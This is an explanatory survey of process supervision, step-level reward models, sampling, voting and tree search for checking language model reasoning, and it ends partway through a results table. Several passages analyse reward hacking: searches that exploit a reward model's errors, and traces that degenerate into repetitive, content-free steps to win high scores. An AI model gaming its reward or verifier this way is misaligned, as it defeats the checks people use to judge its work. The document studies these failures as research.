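# Process supervision and step-level rewards for verifying language model reasoning

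## What does it mean to verify a model's reasoning?

Process supervision means training a language model, or choosing among its outputs, using feedback on the individual steps of its reasoning and not only on its final answer. On problems in mathematics, programming or science, current models usually write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Verifying the reasoning means judging this trace as well as the final answer. Most of the research uses mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but the same methods apply to code, formal proof and questions about cause and effect.

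Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that a correct answer does not imply a correct trace. A model may guess, its training data may have contained the problem, or its mistakes may cancel out. Checking answers alone is simpler, but it can miss faulty reasoning. This is perhaps harmless on an exam question, but it matters more when, for example, a student learns from the steps or a software agent acts on an intermediate result.

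### How a model writes a trace

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe text generation as a loop. The model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. After "So long and thanks for", their example network gives 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". A program draws a random number, picks a token in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. For a problem x, the probability of a whole trace y₁, …, yₙ is therefore a product:

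P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The main theoretical reason why writing a trace helps is that every token becomes input for the tokens after it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that one pass through a network of the usual design performs a fixed number of sequential operations, however hard the problem is. By writing down partial results and reading them back, the model can spend more operations on harder problems.

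Two runs on the same problem usually give different traces, because the random draws differ and one different token changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Traces often vary even when the "temperature" is set to 0, so that the program always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) asked one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so the rounding. With the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

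Judging a trace step by step requires dividing it into steps, and there is no agreed way to do this. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, note that the definition of a step varies with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. Researchers commonly split traces at line breaks. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential OpenAI study, made this easy by training their model to put each step on its own line. Splitting is harder with models that produce long, meandering traces. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), splitting at double line breaks breaks up units of meaning and produces very many steps to label, so its method uses a language model to redraw the boundaries. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ignores the wording and starts a new step after a roughly fixed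 number of tokens.

These choices affect the results. If two lines count as one step, they share a single verdict, so step scores are hard to compare between traces that were divided differently. Belkhiter and colleagues observe that several closed models show users only a summary of the trace. Outsiders then have no trace to divide into steps, and checking the summary does not verify the trace itself.

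### A right answer from two wrong steps

Consider a small word problem. A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, sells 30 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? There are 48 rolls, 18 remain after the sale, and they fill 3 bags. Now suppose a model writes this:

1. Four trays of 12 rolls make 42 rolls.
2. After the sale, 42 − 30 = 12 rolls remain.
3. With 4 rolls to a bag, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 bags.

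The trace reaches the correct answer, 3, because its two errors cancel, so an answer check passes it. A step check should fail line 1, where the product is 6 too low, and line 3, where the bag size is 4 and not 6.

Even here, the verdict on a line depends on what the checker compares it with. The arithmetic in line 3 is correct, since 12 ÷ 4 is 3, and the fault shows only when the line is compared with the wording of the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier call this a failure of groundedness, meaning agreement with the information in the question. In line 2, the subtraction is correct and follows from line 1, but it's false that 12 rolls remain. Lightman and colleagues avoided judging such cases by labelling each solution only up to its first mistake.

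### Policies, verifiers and rewards

The model that writes the traces is the policy. Whatever judges them is a verifier, which may be a program, a proof checker, a language model with instructions to look for mistakes, or a model that researchers have trained for the purpose. Trained verifiers are of two main types. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write them as functions of a problem p and a trace with steps τ₁, …, τₙ:

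- an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution, r = R(p, τ₁, …, τₙ);
- a process reward model (PRM) gives a score to each step in the light of the steps before it, rᵢ = R(p, τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ).

The ORM of Lightman and colleagues reads the entire solution, so *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a little imprecise in describing ORMs as judging only final answers. The ORM's training label does come from the final answer, so the baker trace would enter the training set as a positive example. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading makes this kind of mistake. A PRM could learn from a negative label on line 1, provided that someone or something supplies the label.

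Verifiers can select among finished traces or supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to make high-reward outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running tests on a program. Jurafsky and Martin describe RLVR as the fourth stage of training, after pretraining on web text, instruction tuning and preference alignment. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training reasoning models involves a large amount of RLVR.

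If an RLVR reward depends only on the final answer, the baker trace receives the full reward, and training makes the whole text more probable, including the two false lines. It is less clear how much damage this does, because a policy that habitually multiplies 4 by 12 to get 42 will lose far more rewards than it gains. Liu and colleagues stress two other limits: the check needs a known answer or specification, which many problems lack, and a single verdict at the end gives little information about which steps deserve credit.

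### Four properties of a step

A high score for a step can mean several things, and much confusion in this field comes from running them together.

Verifying a reasoning step most naturally means checking that it is valid, or free of errors. Lee and Hockenmaier find two definitions of validity in the literature. For questions about facts, a step usually counts as valid if it follows from the earlier steps, or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics and logic, a step counts as valid if its calculation or deduction is correct. Nwadike and colleagues also require all the steps in a trace to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

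A step can be valid without being useful. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because the player can then finish with 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 5 = 9 is also correct, but no combination of 9, 6 and 7 gives 24. A step is useful in this sense if it makes progress along some correct solution, so measuring usefulness requires knowing what the correct solutions are.

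One can also judge a step by its chance of success, which is how often the policy reaches the right answer when it continues from that step. Unlike validity, this depends on the policy as much as on the step. An error may barely lower the chance of success if the model tends to notice and fix it, while a sound step may lower it by leading into algebra that the model handles badly. Liu and colleagues also note that a logically correct step does not always have a higher probability of leading to the correct answer. This measure is practical because one can estimate it by sampling continuations and checking their answers, without a human judging any step.

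Finally, one can check whether the model relied on the step. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information that the model actually used, and they propose testing this by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. In the baker trace, one could replace 42 with 60 and let the model continue. If it goes on to 30 remaining rolls and 5 bags of 6, it is using the line. If it still answers 3, the line is weak evidence about where the answer came from, though the model might also have read the line closely enough to correct the false number. Lee and Hockenmaier find that researchers more often use "faithful" to mean consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity.

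### How often correct answers hide flawed steps

Advani (January 2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tried to count cases like the baker's. The study collected 10,734 traces from three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on problems from three datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and ARC (school science). Advani tested each model with four kinds of prompt: a plain one, one that supplied the relevant facts, one that asked the model to review its reasoning for flaws afterwards, and one that asked it to verify each step along the way.

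Language models acting as judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani classed a trace as flawed when its average fell below 0.8. These are the shares of correct answers with a flawed trace behind them:

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
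| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

The headline range of 50–69% covers the averages in the last row. Advani gives the example of a trace that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12, which is the correct answer. But 80 times 0.2 is 16, so this trace also makes two errors that cancel.

There are reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The cut-off is stricter for short traces than for long ones. A four-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.75 and fails, while a five-step trace with one wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. A four-step trace with two half-marks also fails, and "fundamentally flawed", Advani's phrase for failing traces, seems too strong for that. More seriously, the main text and the appendix describe the method differently. They list different judge models and sampling temperatures, and the prompt in the appendix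 tells the judge to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a supplied context fully supports the step. Under that instruction, a true statement from general knowledge could fail, which would inflate the rate of flawed traces, probably most on the fact-heavy questions of HotpotQA.

The study also measured whether the reasoning steps were valid, but it did not alter any steps to test whether the answers depended on them. Advani writes that flawed reasoning produced these answers, but some of the models may have reached the right answer by a route that the trace does not show.

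Still, there is little doubt that models can reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Advani's three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their rates are a poor guide to the large models of late 2026.

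### Steps that make claims about causes

All the errors so far were slips of arithmetic or of reading. A trace can be free of both and go wrong where it draws a conclusion from data. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of an illness and half a mild form, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 50% | 50% |
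| Share who get the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery with the drug | 40% | 90% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |

Of the patients who took the drug, 80% were severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. Only 20% of the other patients were severe cases, so their rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%. A model might write, "Recovery is 50% with the drug and 60% without it, so the drug lowers recovery by 10 points." The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because the drug raises recovery by 20 points in both severe and non-severe cases.

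The figures of 50% and 60% describe an association, written P(recovery | drug), which is what we can infer about one variable from observing another. Deciding whether to use the drug requires the effect of an intervention, written P(recovery | do(drug)), which is what happens when somebody sets the variable from outside. If every patient got the drug, the two severity groups would be weighted by their share of all patients, and recovery would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. If nobody got it, recovery would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%. The observed rates differ from these only because they weight the groups differently. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and recovery, so the observed rates mix its effect with the drug's.

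The second calculation is right only if severity is the sole confounder, which the table cannot establish. That is an assumption about which variables affect which, and researchers often draw such assumptions as a causal graph. A verifier that checks only the arithmetic does not test either of the two skills that *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) treats separately: working out which variables cause which, and reasoning about the effect of one on another.

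A counterfactual question goes further and concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether a severe patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Of 100 severe patients, 40 would recover with the drug and 20 without it, but these rates don't show how many patients belong to both groups. If all 20 are among the 40, the drug made the difference for half of those who took it and recovered. If none are, it made the difference for all of them. Even a perfect randomised trial on severe patients could not narrow this range on its own, because no patient is ever observed both with and without the drug.

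## How much does sampling many traces help?

A trace can go wrong in any of these ways, but another trace for the same problem may not, because the policy samples its tokens at random. Sampling many traces can therefore help, but how much depends on how one uses them.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled trace reaches a correct answer. If a trace is correct with probability p, then k independent traces all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

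1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage does not say which trace is the correct one. A majority vote settles on an answer by counting: it returns the answer a that the largest number of traces reach. Best-of-N gives each of the N traces a score r(yᵢ) and returns the answer of the trace with the highest score. (A PRM first has to combine its step scores into one.)

The chance that at least one trace is correct can be much higher than the chance that the selected answer is correct. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4, with the rest spread thinly over many other answers. Ten traces contain a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. If ties are broken at random, a vote among the ten returns the correct answer only about 35% of the time, slightly more often than a single trace does. With 100 traces this falls to about 11%,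 and with 1,000 it is close to zero, because each answer's share of the votes settles near its probability and the wrong answer is more probable. Best-of-N on the same ten traces could be correct anywhere from almost 0% to 97% of the time, depending on the verifier.

### From 40 traces to 10,000

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) popularized majority voting over traces in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. They sampled 40 traces per question and compared the majority vote with a single trace made by always taking the most probable token. Voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% with Google's PaLM-540B, and from 4.1% to 7.3% with the much weaker UL2-20B. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for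 the trace, adjusted for length, didn't help (74.1% with PaLM).

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, went up to 10,000 traces per problem. To estimate coverage at k from a larger pool of N traces, c of them correct, they calculated the chance that a random choice of k includes a correct one:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 3 of 10 traces are correct, two traces chosen at random include at least one correct trace with probability 1 − C(7, 2)/C(10, 2) = 1 − 21/45, or about 53%.

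Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising over the whole range tested. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of issues in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The tests identify the successful attempt, so higher coverage means more solved issues. MATH, a set of competition problems, had no comparable way to identify correct answers, so Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model. Between 100 and 10,000 traces, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

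Some of the coverage on MATH may come from lucky guesses, because a trace counts as correct if its final answer is correct. Brown and colleagues read 105 traces with correct answers from the same Llama model on GSM8K and judged the reasoning sound in 96. Advani's figure for Llama-3-8B on the same dataset was 59.2% flawed traces, and the gap is another reason to think that Advani's judges were too strict. But Brown and colleagues checked only one fairly capable model on easy problems. Lucky guesses probably explain more of the gain for the much smaller Pythia-160M, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one trace to 57% with 10,000.

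### Current reasoning models

The early results might not carry over to models that RLVR has trained to write long traces. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, measured several open ones on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science questions. They sampled 128 traces per problem (64 for Ministral). The table gives the accuracy of a single trace, followed by the level at which the majority vote stopped improving:

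| | GPT-OSS-120B | Nemotron3-30B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8% → 50.0% | 29.5% → 49.3% | 9.1% → 14.2% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 58.9% → 76.0% | 70.8% → 81.0% | 27.0% → 46.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 78.9% → 90.0% | 90.2% → 96.7% | 34.5% → 57.6% |
| Brumo 2025 | 71.3% → 83.3% | 81.6% → 93.2% | 42.1% → 69.8% |

Voting still adds between 5 and 28 points. Most of the gain comes early. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B needed about 45,000 tokens per problem for three quarters of the improvement and 2.5 million for 99% of it. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, which have less room to improve on such competitions.

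The gap between coverage and selection also persists when a model compares pairs of its own candidates. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested this method, called V₁, with GPT-OSS-20B. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, more comparisons brought little improvement after a point, for every number of candidates tried. On HMMT 2025, the model's selections still fell significantly short of a perfect selector's.

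### Errors that all the traces share

Additional traces come from the same distribution, so they give a better estimate of what the policy tends to answer without changing that tendency. If a policy takes the hospital's recovery rates at face value in 95% of its traces, a vote will almost always give the answer that the drug lowers recovery, and the near-unanimous agreement would look like confirmation.

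This also explains why coverage rises more slowly than the average accuracy suggests. If a policy solves one problem half the time and another never, its average accuracy is 25%. With p = 0.25, the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten traces, but actual coverage is 50% because the second problem stays unsolved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the same pattern in the Llama-3-8B traces that Brown and colleagues released. The model solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would mean 96% coverage at ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Coverage calculated from each problem's own solve rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

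The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) claims that failures fall exponentially as samples are added only for independent samples and a perfect selector. A second model helps only if it succeeds where the first fails, and often it does not. In Iyengar's data, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two would have added 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it added 1.6.

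Verifiers share errors too. Iyengar examined how eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Using the majority verdict of nine randomly chosen judges instead of the verdict of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The extra calls did not help on MATH-500, but on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points with 64 candidates to choose from.

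### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose one resamples until a verifier accepts a trace. On some problem, 10% of the policy's traces are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 traces it accepts 9 correct and 18 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right one time in three. Resampling after a rejection doesn't alter these proportions. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, write the general case as

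accuracy of an accepted answer = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

where π is the policy's accuracy on the problem, T the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts (the true positive rate) and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false positive rate).

The number of traces affects only the chance that the verifier accepts something. If s = Tπ + F(1 − π) is the probability that it accepts a given trace, Iyengar's formula for submitting a correct answer after N traces is (Tπ / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). In the example this gives:

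| Traces | At least one is correct | Verifier accepts at least one | Submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 79% | 26% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% | 32% |
| 50 | 99% | 100% | 33% |

With a single trace, the verifier slightly lowers accuracy because it rejects some correct answers and there is no other attempt to choose instead. Iyengar observed this with software agents on SWE-Bench Verified, where filtering single attempts through a language-model verifier lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

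The limit disappears if F is zero, as with a sound proof checker. But *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that accurate verifiers are rare. Unit tests miss unusual inputs, and automatic checks in mathematics often recognise only some valid answers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the limit for programming. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple tasks that each have an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether a program was correct. For each model, they generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, and measured how often a program that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. This share is the highest accuracy that unlimited resampling can achieve, and it was lower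 for weaker models. For several of them, it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized mistakes. A correct program scored 1, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed amount, and finding no passing program scored 0. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. A policy usually solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

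The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, and people wrote those tests, whereas a deployed system would often have to generate its own. The exact limits are therefore weak evidence about other settings, but the reasoning behind them applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

In Iyengar's replication, the tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those by the weak Vicuna-7B. The apparent contradiction arises because the two studies divide by different totals. Stronger models make subtler mistakes but fewer of them, so more of their wrong programs can pass the tests even while fewer of their passing programs are wrong. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. Then wrong programs that pass make up 3.1% of the strong model's output, compared with 90% that are correct, so about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. For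 the weak model they make up 1.35%, compared with 10% that are correct, so about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

### When the highest score is wrong

A verifier that gives scores can be made as strict as desired by raising the threshold a trace must reach to be accepted. Plotting T against F for every possible threshold gives the verifier's ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a given problem, this curve and π fully determine the accuracy of both best-of-N and resampling until acceptance.

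What matters with very many traces is the slope of the curve at the origin, T′(0), which says how many times likelier a correct answer is than a wrong one to pass the strictest thresholds. Unless some correct answers score above all the wrong ones, the accuracy of both methods approaches

T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π)

With π = 0.1, a slope of 4.5 again gives an accuracy of one third, and reaching 90% would take a slope of 81. If the ROC curve is concave, resampling until the verifier accepts a trace is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of traces, but its accuracy has the same limit.

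With few traces, by contrast, the other end of the curve matters, where the verifier only has to throw out the worst answers. We therefore can't use results from small samples to predict how well a verifier will do with large ones. Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K questions while two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The two verifiers did equally well with few traces per question, but their performance differed clearly with more.

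More traces can also make best-of-N worse. Suppose one trace in 1,000 contains a wrong answer that the verifier scores above everything else. Best-of-N then returns such an answer 1% of the time with 10 traces, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000, even if the verifier judges all other traces perfectly. This is a form of reward hacking, even though nobody has trained the policy on the scores.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

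C/N + ε√N

where C is larger if the policy rarely produces the comparison policy's answers, and ε is the verifier's typical error (the root of its mean squared error on the policy's answers). The first term falls with N because good answers become more likely to appear. The second grows because the search reaches rare answers that the verifier overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the loss really does grow in this way. Dorner and colleagues show that it cannot happen when answers are simply right or wrong and the ROC curve is concave. These results are compatible, since a wrong answer with the top score makes the curve non-concave.

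As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which picks an answer at random, favoring higher scores but capping how much a score can raise an answer's original probability. With a tenfold cap, the bad answer in the example would come up at most about 1% of the time, however many traces one drew. In their GSM8K experiments, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of their method did not decline. However, the cap needs tuning, and they prove that no selection method can fully make up for an inaccurate verifier.

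### Checking whether an answer comes back

Prefix consistency, from Iwase and colleagues, needs no separate verifier. It cuts off the last quarter of each trace and has the model write a new ending. If the new ending reaches the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If the answers differ, each gets a smaller vote, which was an eighth in the version that saved the most tokens overall.

This works because correct answers come back more often than wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, the rates were 66.0% and 22.3%. Applied to the policy that is right 30% of the time and gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, these rates would yield full votes for the correct answer in 0.3 × 66% = 20% of cases and for the wrong one in 0.4 × 22.3% = 9%. The small votes are too few to reverse this, so the correct answer wins. When there are only two possible answers, Iwase and colleagues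 prove that with enough traces the weighted vote succeeds if

p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

where r_C and r_W are the rates at which correct and wrong answers come back. Here the threshold is 25%, while an ordinary vote needs more than 50%.

The method returned correct answers more often in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. It matched ordinary majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and 21 times fewer in the best case. But for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single trace already solved 90.2% of problems, the method needed 44% more tokens than ordinary voting.

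Errors that persist under resampling remain a problem. When the last quarter of each trace was regenerated, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its wrong answers 61.7% of the time on AIME 2025, possibly because the mistake was in the part that was kept. On the science questions, Nemotron2-9B repeated correct answers 45.0% of the time and wrong ones 37.5%, so repetition did little to distinguish them.

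## Does searching more deeply beat sampling more widely?

Independent traces cannot build on one another. If a trace goes wrong in its second line, the policy still generates every line after it, and if another trace opens well, only that trace benefits. Search methods try to make better use of the same number of tokens by judging unfinished traces and deciding which to extend, drop or revise, but unfinished traces are harder to judge than finished ones.

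### Beam search and how it loses a good branch

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial traces and extends them one step at a time. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the policy samples N first steps, a PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M. The policy then writes M continuations of each, which gives N candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the traces reach an answer.

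Take N = 6 and M = 3, so that two partial traces survive each round and each gets three continuations. The task is the Game of 24 with 4, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the search has kept two first steps, 5 + 7 = 12 and 4 + 5 = 9, and the next round looks like this (the scores are invented):

| Kept so far | Next step | Numbers left | Can still make 24? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 7 = 12 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 12, 24 | No | 0.90 |
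| 5 + 7 = 12 | 12 − 6 = 6 | 4, 6 | Yes | 0.55 |
| 5 + 7 = 12 | 12 × 4 = 48 | 6, 48 | No | 0.20 |
| 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 6 = 15 | 7, 15 | No | 0.60 |
| 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 6, 16 | No | 0.40 |
| 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 × 7 = 63 | 6, 63 | No | 0.10 |

A scorer could easily overrate 4 × 6 = 24 because it reaches the target number, even though the player still has to use the 12. The search keeps the candidates scored 0.90 and 0.60 and discards 12 − 6 = 6, the only one that can succeed, so every continuation in the last round must fail, however many the policy writes. Best-of-N would have let the discarded trace continue to 6 × 4 = 24, which is easy to recognize as correct.

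Such errors accumulate. If each round contains one good branch and the scorer drops it 5% of the time, the branch has a 60% chance of surviving 10 rounds and a 36% chance of surviving 20. Keeping more branches reduces the risk of losing the good one, and *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) found larger gains from beam search than from following a single path.

### Trees, lookahead and rollouts

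Beam search is one way to search a tree of partial traces. Yao and colleagues popularized this kind of tree search in 2023 as tree of thoughts. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) explains that each node holds the problem and the steps so far, the policy proposes several next steps, and an evaluator, often just a prompted language model, scores them so that the search can prune the weak ones. Best-first search instead always extends the highest-scoring partial trace, even if it passed over that trace earlier. In the example, it could return to 12 − 6 = 6 once the continuations of the higher-scoring traces had scored below 0.55.

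Lookahead search is meant to improve the scores themselves. Before a step is scored, the policy writes up to k further steps, and the PRM's score at the end of this preview becomes the step's score. With k = 1, the preview in the example would turn 4 and 6 into 24, but it could only turn 12 and 24 into something else, such as 36. Snell and colleagues count N × (k + 1) samples for lookahead search, so one step of lookahead doubles the number of samples used by beam search and three steps quadruple it.

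Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead all the way to an answer. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, break it into four phases, which repeat until the budget runs out:

1. Selection: start from the problem and follow promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: have the policy write new next steps there.
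3. Rollout: let the policy continue from a new step to a final answer.
4. Backpropagation: score the finished trace, then update the average score and visit count of every step that led to it.

Selection has to balance steps that look good against steps that the search has hardly tried. A common rule picks the step with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

where Q is the step's average score, n its number of visits, N the number of visits to its parent, and c a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose one step averages 0.6 over 10 visits and its only rival 0.5 over 2. With c = 0.5 the values are 0.85 and 1.06, so the search tries the rival next. A bad score does less damage here than in beam search, because later rollouts can correct the average, but every correction costs a rollout. (Researchers also use such trees to produce training labels for PRMs.)

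### Revising one long trace

A policy can also search inside a single trace. It tries an approach, flags a problem with something like "Wait", and goes back to an earlier point. No separate model scores the steps. The failed attempt stays in the context, where it can inform the next one, whereas beam search discards it.

Some models revise their reasoning unprompted, and others have to be prompted or forced to. One method is to ask the model for a critique and then a revision. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes another, budget forcing, in which the program blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and can insert "Wait" instead.

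Revision can destroy correct answers as well as repair wrong ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd

where p is the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. Revision helps only if p < r/(r + d). With r = 10% and d = 5%, a policy that is right 60% of the time gains one point, and one that is right 80% of the time loses two. A better policy therefore needs a better reviser just to break even.

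### What the 2024 comparison found

Snell and colleagues compared the guided methods on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* and budgets of up to 256 samples. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead generally did worst at the same budget.

The results differed greatly by problem difficulty, which the averages don't show. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups according to how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

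They attribute this to search over-exploiting the PRM. On an easy problem, the policy already produces many correct traces and the PRM mostly recognises them, so a stronger search can improve little and mainly amplifies irrelevant features that the PRM scores highly. Some of the selected traces ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others were only one or two steps long. The same reward hacking makes best-of-N performance decline with very many samples, but beam search selects for high PRM scores at every step. On harder problems, correct traces are rare enough that even flawed guidance helps.

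If the best method depends on the problem, a system should choose it per problem. Snell and colleagues call this compute-optimal scaling: for a problem q and a budget N, pick the settings θ (the method, the beam width and so on) that maximize the chance of a correct answer,

θ*(q, N) = argmax_θ P(correct | θ, N, q)

They found the best settings for each difficulty group on half of the problems and applied them to the other half. At some budgets, this nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the samples (16 instead of 64). But they did not count the compute needed to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem even when they used a PRM's scores instead of known answers. The method reduces total compute only if a system can estimate difficulty with far less compute.

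They also trained a model to revise its answers. A sequence of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent samples, provided that a verifier or a vote chose among all the answers in the sequence. This selection was needed because the next revision turned about 38% of correct answers into incorrect ones. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while a mix of revisions and independent samples worked best on hard ones.

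*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported even stronger results for search. When the method was tuned to the policy, the PRM and the problem difficulty, a model with 7 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME.

### Guided search in later tests

Tree search did less well in later comparisons. This table combines mathematics results from Cinquin and colleagues and from *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). All the methods except majority voting use a PRM.

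| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 23 test sets (Cinquin) | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH (Li) | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.4% | 64% | 57% |
| Best-of-N | 72.7% | 61% | 62% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 73% | 56% |
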